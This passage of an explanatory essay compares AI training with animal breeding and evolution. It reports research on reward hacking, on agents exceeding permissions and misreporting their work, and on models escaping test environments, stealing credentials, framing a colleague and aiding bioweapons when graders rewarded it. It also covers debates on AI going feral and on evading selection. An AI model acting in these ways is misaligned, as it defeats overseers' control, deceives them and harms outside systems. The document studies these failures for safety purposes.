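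They offer few firm recommendations, and their examples from nature include both successes and failures. Dogs and foxes responded well to breeding, but "killer bees" came from an attempt to produce more honey. Australians released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem. People controlled which dogs and foxes bred, while the bees and toads bred by themselves in the wild.

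### Agents that revise themselves

Some AI agents now change themselves as they work, which can also change how safely they behave. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that revised their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow), and checked each type of revision for harmful changes that nobody had asked for.

One coding agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and saved strategies that had helped. Its underlying language model did not change, but with the saved strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

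In another experiment, a program searched for better workflows for a coding agent over 20 rounds, scoring them only on ordinary programming tasks. The best workflow produced three answers independently and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though this design looks harmless. The final step tended to select the most detailed answer, and for a harmful request that could be the one with working malicious code.

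These losses resemble correlated responses, since the agents improved at something else and nobody selected for fewer refusals. But not all of them came from selection, because the coding agent with the memory collected notes without any population to choose from. The workflow search is closer to breeding, but its agent already refused only about a third of harmful requests.

Such changes can be gradual or sudden. When models trained themselves on problems they had made up, their safety declined gradually. Shao and colleagues also tested a simulated customer-service agent every ten rounds, and it stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

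Gradual decline is harder to catch if the designer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the refusal rate starts at 99% and drops by a tenth of a percentage point per generation. The designer would need about 160,000 test requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting one such drop by the usual statistical standard. After 100 generations the rate would be 89%, and fewer than 100 requests each to that version and the original would probably show the difference. Designers should therefore test each version against the original ancestor as well as its parent.

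A breeder of software, unlike a breeder of hens, can also restore a saved copy from before the change. Repairing the changed agent worked less well. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate. Adding a safety instruction to the evolved workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Further safety training of one self-trained model raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was also below its original level.

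Newer systems can change several parts of an agent at once. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, helper agents, skills and memory during one continuous run. The system can also combine these revisions with updates to the underlying model. Such a system has no natural break between generations for testing, so the designer has to create one.

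### The dispute about domestication

People still decided what to optimise in these experiments. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether that will remain true and whether it is enough.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection because AI systems differ, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some features spread more than others. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, so he expected competition to produce AI systems that put their own persistence and power ahead of human interests.

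Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet the same conditions, and argue that what matters is who controls reproduction. Dog breeders often favoured obedience and kept aggressive animals from breeding, and AI companies can likewise remove systems that seem deceitful or power-hungry. On this view, today's AI systems are domesticated and would "go feral" only if they began copying themselves without human control. They point out that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal.

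Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that an intelligent system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, and they answer that this assumes the selfishness is already there. The organisms that stopped copying themselves during Ofria's test are a partial counterexample, because selection produced concealment in organisms that had no intentions. But those organisms copied themselves and competed for space, so copying faster helped them regardless of what Ofria wanted. A company's models gain no such advantage from hiding something unless the company or somebody else makes more copies of the ones that do.

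In an opposing view published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people bred animals for traits, such as milk or coat colour, that had little to do with how controllable the animals were. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help the systems deceive people and escape control. They add that a dangerous organism need not be clever. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolved physical robots could do serious harm even if they were only as intelligent as an animal.

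Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, so it cannot use its strength against its operators. The example is therefore weak evidence about agents that write code and use the internet.

This disagreement is partly about the genetic correlation between ability and resistance to control, which nobody has measured. If it were 0.5, developers could keep resistance constant and lose little of their progress under the earlier assumptions. At 0.95 they would lose most of it, and a company in a race might not accept that. Müller and colleagues give reasons to expect a link but don't estimate its size. Boudry's best evidence on the other side is that AI companies retrain models that misbehave and that, according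 to an analyst he cites, newer models score better on alignment tests. Those scores are weaker evidence than they seem if the models can recognise the tests.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people select. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like an ecology than like breeding. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers with different tastes bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and that differing aims make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. If somebody breeds a model for scams, he argues, the harm comes from that person's intentions. He is right that this is not blind evolution, but that hardly helps the original designer, who can remove a trait from their own models but cannot control other people's copies.

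Müller and colleagues' strongest argument is that once agents copy themselves, imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up removes 99% of a billion self-copying agents, but one in a million has a mutation that makes it immune. Ten million ordinary agents and a thousand immune ones survive. After four clean-ups, with no copying in between, only ten ordinary agents are left alongside the thousand immune ones, so the next population will descend almost entirely from immune agents. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control of AI reproduction to be complete.

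Boudry accepts this argument and expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral. He doubts that this would be a catastrophe, because computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He notes an exception, since our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction. That was a contest between a clever species and less clever ones, so it is the most worrying precedent if AI systems become more capable than humans. Boudry answers that feral AI systems would also have to compete with domesticated ones on our side.

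### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry sent a shorter version of his argument to the journal that had published the biologists' paper. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but said the biologists had overstated how close it was. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July. They repeated that people will have to judge complex systems from the outside, and they appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability but say it could allow evolution outside human control to begin.

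Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. Breeding can work without understanding, as when dog breeders judged their animals from the outside for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a badly bred dog can hurt only the people near it, while a fault in a widely used AI system could affect millions of people at once before anyone could select against it.

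He also argues that a model's apparent deception differs from deception in nature, because whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies. A commenter on the essay pointed to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but it isn't an example of evolution out of human control, which would also need copies that vary, inherit their differences and persist because of them.

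Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, which leaves the practical problem of deciding when a system is close enough to evolving to need special controls. Rana and Singh proposed a way to do this in the same journal on 10 July. They would check whether a system:

- can copy itself or start new instances without a person;
- keeps changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code that later versions inherit;
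- has some way of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code;
- is under selection, whether from benchmarks, the market or the need to avoid detection;
- can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

The forager's search has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents can't copy themselves or reach anything outside the simulation. An agent that revises its own memory while browsing the internet may lack only the ability to start new copies. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of each version, including its prompts, memory and tools, and to test before release that they can shut the agents down. They would also ban agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

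The ancestry records would help with the problems described above, because a designer who finds a fault could trace when it appeared and which other versions inherited it. The thresholds are less developed. Rana and Singh call for measurable ones, but most of their conditions are prohibitions or required safeguards, and they don't say how much inheritance or selection should trigger them. A company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether an agent that saves a few notes for its successor has crossed a threshold.

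## Whether the same limits hold for systems trained by gradient descent

Boudry and the biologists disagree about whether AI systems could start to evolve, but companies train nearly all of today's large models by gradient descent rather than by breeding. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. A designer who trains a network this way learns much more from each trial than one who breeds it, but it is less clear that they can foresee or correct more of what the network will do.

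### A score and a gradient

The small network that could run the forager has 44 parameters. Suppose the designer has a list of the right actions for 200 sensor patterns and measures the network's error against it. To find out by trial how each parameter affects this error, the designer would have to score the network 45 times, once as it is and once with each parameter slightly changed. A network with a billion parameters would have to be scored a billion and one times. Gradient descent calculates all these effects at once by working backwards through the network's arithmetic. This takes only a few times as much computing as running the network, however many parameters it has.

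Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change, and the forager's food count does not. A tiny change to a weight usually changes none of the agent's actions, so the count stays the same and the slope is zero. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by making the actions partly random and then raising the probability of the actions taken in attempts that scored well. It adjusts every parameter, but the score is its only information about how good an attempt was.

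Language models go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next word in a large amount of text, where every word provides a correction. Later, companies train them by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a whole attempt may receive a single score. At that stage a company has to write the environments and scoring rules, as the forager's designer does, and can leave the same sorts of loopholes in them.

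A gradient also doesn't indicate what a parameter is for. Training records could show that raising a certain weight by 0.0003 reduced the error, but nobody had a reason in mind for the new value, just as nobody had one for any entry in the forager's table.

### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

One simple kind of evolution is nearly the same as gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a single network with parameters $x_i$ and error $U$. Their procedure mutates the network by adding a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every parameter. It keeps the mutated network if the error doesn't rise, and otherwise goes back to the old one, then repeats.

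About half of all very small mutations reduce the error, so the ones it keeps lean slightly downhill. Whitelam and colleagues proved that as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the average movement per mutation becomes

$$\frac{d\langle x_i \rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{1}{|\nabla U|}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\partial U/\partial x_i$ is the slope for one parameter and $|\nabla U|$ is the combined size of all the slopes. This is gradient descent with steps of a fixed length. If the procedure also accepts some harmful mutations, with a probability that falls exponentially as the harm grows, the average movement is ordinary gradient descent. In simulations, the match also held for mutations of realistic size, in both shallow and deep networks.

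A single run is also very noisy. Each mutation moves the network about $0.4\sigma$ downhill on average, but the accepted mutations also move it randomly in every other direction. If the slopes stay roughly constant, the formulas imply that the downhill distance exceeds the random wandering only after about $\pi$ mutations per parameter, which is about 140 mutations for the forager's network and over three billion for a network with a billion parameters.

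If a parameter has no effect on the error, gradient descent leaves it unchanged, while mutation lets it drift, as it does with the unscored rows of the forager's table. Gradient descent is therefore better at preserving a network's existing good behaviour when the score ignores it, provided the new task doesn't depend on the same parameters.

The proof covers one network of fixed structure that changes by tiny amounts. Whitelam and colleagues say that it does not extend to populations whose members exchange information or to searches that change a network's wiring. It also doesn't cover the forager's table or AlphaEvolve's programs, because a change from "turn left" to "step forward" can't be made tiny. Where the proof does apply, mutation and gradient descent follow the same slopes of the error, so switching from mutation to gradients does not fix a flaw in how the error is defined.

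### The argument from human evolution

Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out a mismatch between what natural selection favoured and what humans want, and many people who worry about the aims of AI systems base their arguments on it.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguished the objective used to select a system during training from the objective the system itself pursues, if it has learned to search for ways of achieving something. Training acts on a system's behaviour, so the two objectives can differ as long as they recommend the same behaviour in the training situations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe AI systems as grown rather than crafted, since engineers understand the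 training procedure but not the numbers it produces. They conclude that training a system for a goal does not guarantee that it will have that goal.

Soares had also made a claim about timing, which he called the "sharp left turn". Our ape ancestors ate and mated by instinct, and couldn't have reasoned about the effect on their genes. When humans became able to reason about it, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of their genes. Soares expects that when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve, its good behaviour will similarly fail to carry over to the new situation. If he is right, a designer's long experience with weaker systems could be a poor guide to a much stronger one.

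### Objections to the comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 to comparing the training of AI models with evolution. Natural selection acted on genomes, which specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. It can't directly adjust the detailed knowledge and habits that a person learns during life. Training an AI model directly adjusts the network that produces its outputs, so Pope considers it more like learning within a lifetime. That comparison is less alarming, because people do tend to value things they found rewarding while growing up.

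This is a good objection to treating a language model's training as a repeat of human evolution. It is weaker when a search evolves agents that then learn for themselves. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks to learn which objects were food. Like humans, these networks were shaped by both evolution and their own learning, and the designers controlled only the evolution.

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that humans have done extremely well as measured by the number of copies of their genes, with a population he puts at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out, though he admits that we could only be here to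 look if our own ancestors had avoided this. He also thinks that some people consciously want many descendants, and that their genes would spread if other motives failed.

A commenter replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species thrives. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than their neighbours, but everyone has 20% fewer once the whole population carries it. The gene spreads at every stage, and the population ends up reproducing at $1.05 \times 0.8 = 84\%$ of its old rate. By this standard, people who choose to have fewer children than they could are departing from what selection favours. Cannell answered that selection between groups opposes such genes, and that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure.

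Cannell and his critic can both be right, because Cannell is judging how well the species has done, while his critic is comparing people's aims with the selection that shaped them. A designer has to care about both. Humans are numerous, so a mismatch in aims need not ruin the result, at least so far. But as another commenter pointed out, the people with the most freedom to choose how many children to have often choose few, and a designer would want to know what a system does once it has similar freedom.

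One could also deny that selection aimed at fitness. Belyaev bred foxes for calmness. The calm ones had the highest fitness, but this only measured how strongly he favoured them, and the breeding hadn't failed just because the foxes didn't try to maximise their descendants. In nature, the favoured traits keep changing. Soot in English cities favoured dark moths, and cleaner air later favoured light ones. Selection gave humans a liking for sex, a wish for children and an urge to look after them, and most people still have all three. On this view, a company that trains a model for one fixed trait can expect the model to have it.

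Keeping the reward constant removes one source of mismatch, but training can still reward two behaviours without distinguishing between them. In CoinRun, the reward never changed, and the agents still learned to ignore the coin.

Steven Byrnes reviewed the debate in January 2025. He agreed with the critics that human evolution is not a great analogy for AI training, but he took the worry behind the analogy seriously for systems that keep learning on their own. Such a system can detect a false belief because plans based on it fail. It gets no similar signal when its aims drift from what people wanted, because a plan that serves the wrong aim can still succeed.

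The conclusion doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues from how companies train today's models that future ones could learn to deceive people for higher reward and could learn unwanted goals that carry over to new situations. Human evolution proves that a selection process can produce minds with aims of their own, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often this will happen in trained networks. Experiments on those networks are better evidence for that.

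### Reward hacking that spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published one such experiment, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the company's real training environments, where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming contests. This looks like what breeders call a correlated response, since nobody had rewarded the other misbehaviour.

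Outsiders couldn't check this on Anthropic's own models, so researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on four public models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS. Golechha, Black and Bloom report the work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They wrote about 70,000 artificial documents describing three tricks, trained the models on them, and then rewarded the models for passing the tests on programming problems where the tricks worked. They did two runs per model, with different seeds.

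Both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. Six tests then measured misbehaviour, one of them by giving the model a chance to frame a colleague:

| Model and run | Average over the tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% |

Golechha and colleagues also trained baseline models in the same way but with the tricks disabled. The larger Olmo model behaved clearly worse than its baseline. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because its baseline had also drifted towards misbehaviour. The documents alone had already made the larger model behave somewhat worse before any reinforcement learning.

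In another version, the researchers described the tricks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most runs, but they misbehaved less on average than the smaller Olmo model did after reading the documents. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, one GPT-OSS model behaved better than before. A designer could therefore have predicted the cheating with some confidence, but not how far it would spread. Changing only the seed also made a large difference, as in the two rates for framing a colleague.

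Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic later tried the experiment on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never attacked systems without permission.

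The comparison with the earlier model doesn't by itself separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much further training. Golechha and colleagues' baseline with the tricks disabled separates the two better. Qi and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and present reward hacking only as a plausible contributor to the security incidents of 2026.

The model seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation motives or research sabotage. Its reasoning was strongly directed at satisfying the grader, and anyone who knew this could roughly forecast when it would be dangerous. Someone relying only on ordinary behavioural tests would probably have missed the problem. The researchers say that auditing models is becoming very hard.

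After Anthropic's models got into outside systems during tests, the company wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had not deliberately trained these models to misbehave. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. These tests should help with the next model, but Anthropic could write them only because it had seen the failure.

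### An evolutionary method that cheated less

If reinforcement learning encourages cheating, some form of evolution might do better. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared the two on language models with up to eight billion parameters. In each round, their method makes 30 copies of a model, adds random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then changes the original model's parameters $\theta$ by

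$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, $Z_n$ is how many standard deviations its score was above the average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If a weight was higher in the copies that did well and lower in those that did badly, the sum raises it. One score per copy thus becomes a correction for every parameter, though a very noisy one.

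Researchers trained seven models on a puzzle that requires using arithmetic on a few given numbers to reach a target number. Evolution raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, while two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, raised it by about 18 and 21 points with the same number of trials. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution but never passed 0.5% with reinforcement learning.

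By the earlier calculation, 30 copies a round should be far too few for a model with billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues don't know why the method works, but suggest that tuning an already trained model may require changes in only a few independent directions. If so, they are refining abilities the model gained through gradient descent, and the result doesn't show that evolution could have produced the model from scratch.

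To compare cheating under GRPO and evolution, the researchers scored one model's answers only on how close their length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the right answer is "Red", any three characters get full marks. Training with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Evolution never produced such strings, even without a penalty.

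Qiu and colleagues suggest that because reinforcement learning adds randomness to each piece of the answer, the model can produce a meaningless symbol by chance, score well with it, and learn to repeat it. Their method instead adds randomness to the parameters and favours models that still score well when their parameters change slightly, so a trick that works only at one exact setting would gain little. This resembles Jakobi's remedy of varying a simulation, but the researchers say they still need direct evidence for their explanation.

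The experiment's main comparison has only eight evolutionary runs, four at each of two settings. Even a method that cheats in 31% of runs would have a 5% chance of eight clean ones. Evolution also doesn't prevent cheating in general, since the falling creatures, the deleted files and the fake speedups all came from evolutionary searches. A trick that works across a wide range of parameters would have plenty of high-scoring neighbours, so evolution could still find it. Still, the experiment suggests that the choice of training method can affect which loopholes a system finds, even when the scoring is the same.

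### Correcting failures that people can measure

Once people have seen a fault, they have more ways to correct it in a trained model than in the forager. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. For each of ten known faults, including deception, flattery, seeking power and reward hacking, they chose a small public model for the agents to repair.

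For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results and build on each other's code. The setup is a lot like AlphaEvolve, with an evolutionary search over training methods and ordinary training of the model within each trial.

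The researchers made the score hard to cheat. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third got zero. An ordinary average would have given it 40%. They disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents.

The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods they chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the score came from just one benchmark, the results did not carry over.

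The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test an idea and improve it. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally good, the top score would typically have been too high by more than two and a half standard deviations of measurement error.

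Some of the agents tried to exploit this. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

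In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, while the released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Both scores cover only the ten faults, and the early version had already received some training for good behaviour.

This is strong evidence that designers can reduce a fault once they have several good measures of it, but it is hardly evidence that they can foresee faults, because people had already seen and studied all ten. Chen and colleagues say their agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no benchmark. New failures also keep appearing. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report four more in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

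Automated correction can also fail without anyone noticing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research by AI agents could contain systematic errors that neither people nor the agents spot, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They worry that such errors would create false confidence, whereas a team that knows it has found no solution can wait. They expect such errors mainly in work that is hard to judge, which Chen and colleagues left out.

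### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests revealed problems it had not foreseen. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

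Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the main improvement in OpenAI's new ChatGPT model was that it was designed to work more independently and not give up easily at an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes went too far and tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely to mislead people about what it had and hadn't done. Training a model to get past obstacles could plausibly make it worse at respecting permissions, because a missing permission is also an obstacle. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates this possible cause from others.

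OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but some measures of this behaviour got worse again in GPT-6.1. A forecast that extended the earlier improvement would have missed this reversal. This is only one case, but it involved closely related models from a company that was watching for this kind of fault.

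The case is more encouraging as an example of correction. The tests revealed the fault before customers had the model, and OpenAI abandoned a planned release because of it. The forager's designer does the same when they discard a winner that fails its fresh tests. But discarding a model doesn't repair it, and Origo reports that OpenAI may use the underlying model for further training, which would carry over its abilities and perhaps some of its faults.

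OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's account of the launch covers the model's professional work and efficiency but includes no test results on permissions or honesty. Someone would have to give both models the same tests, including some not used in training Astra, to find out whether it corrects the fault.

Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Like the guard in front of the forager's motors, this restriction works without anyone having to predict what a model would do online. It protects outsiders during training, but not once the model is finished and customers want to use it on the internet.
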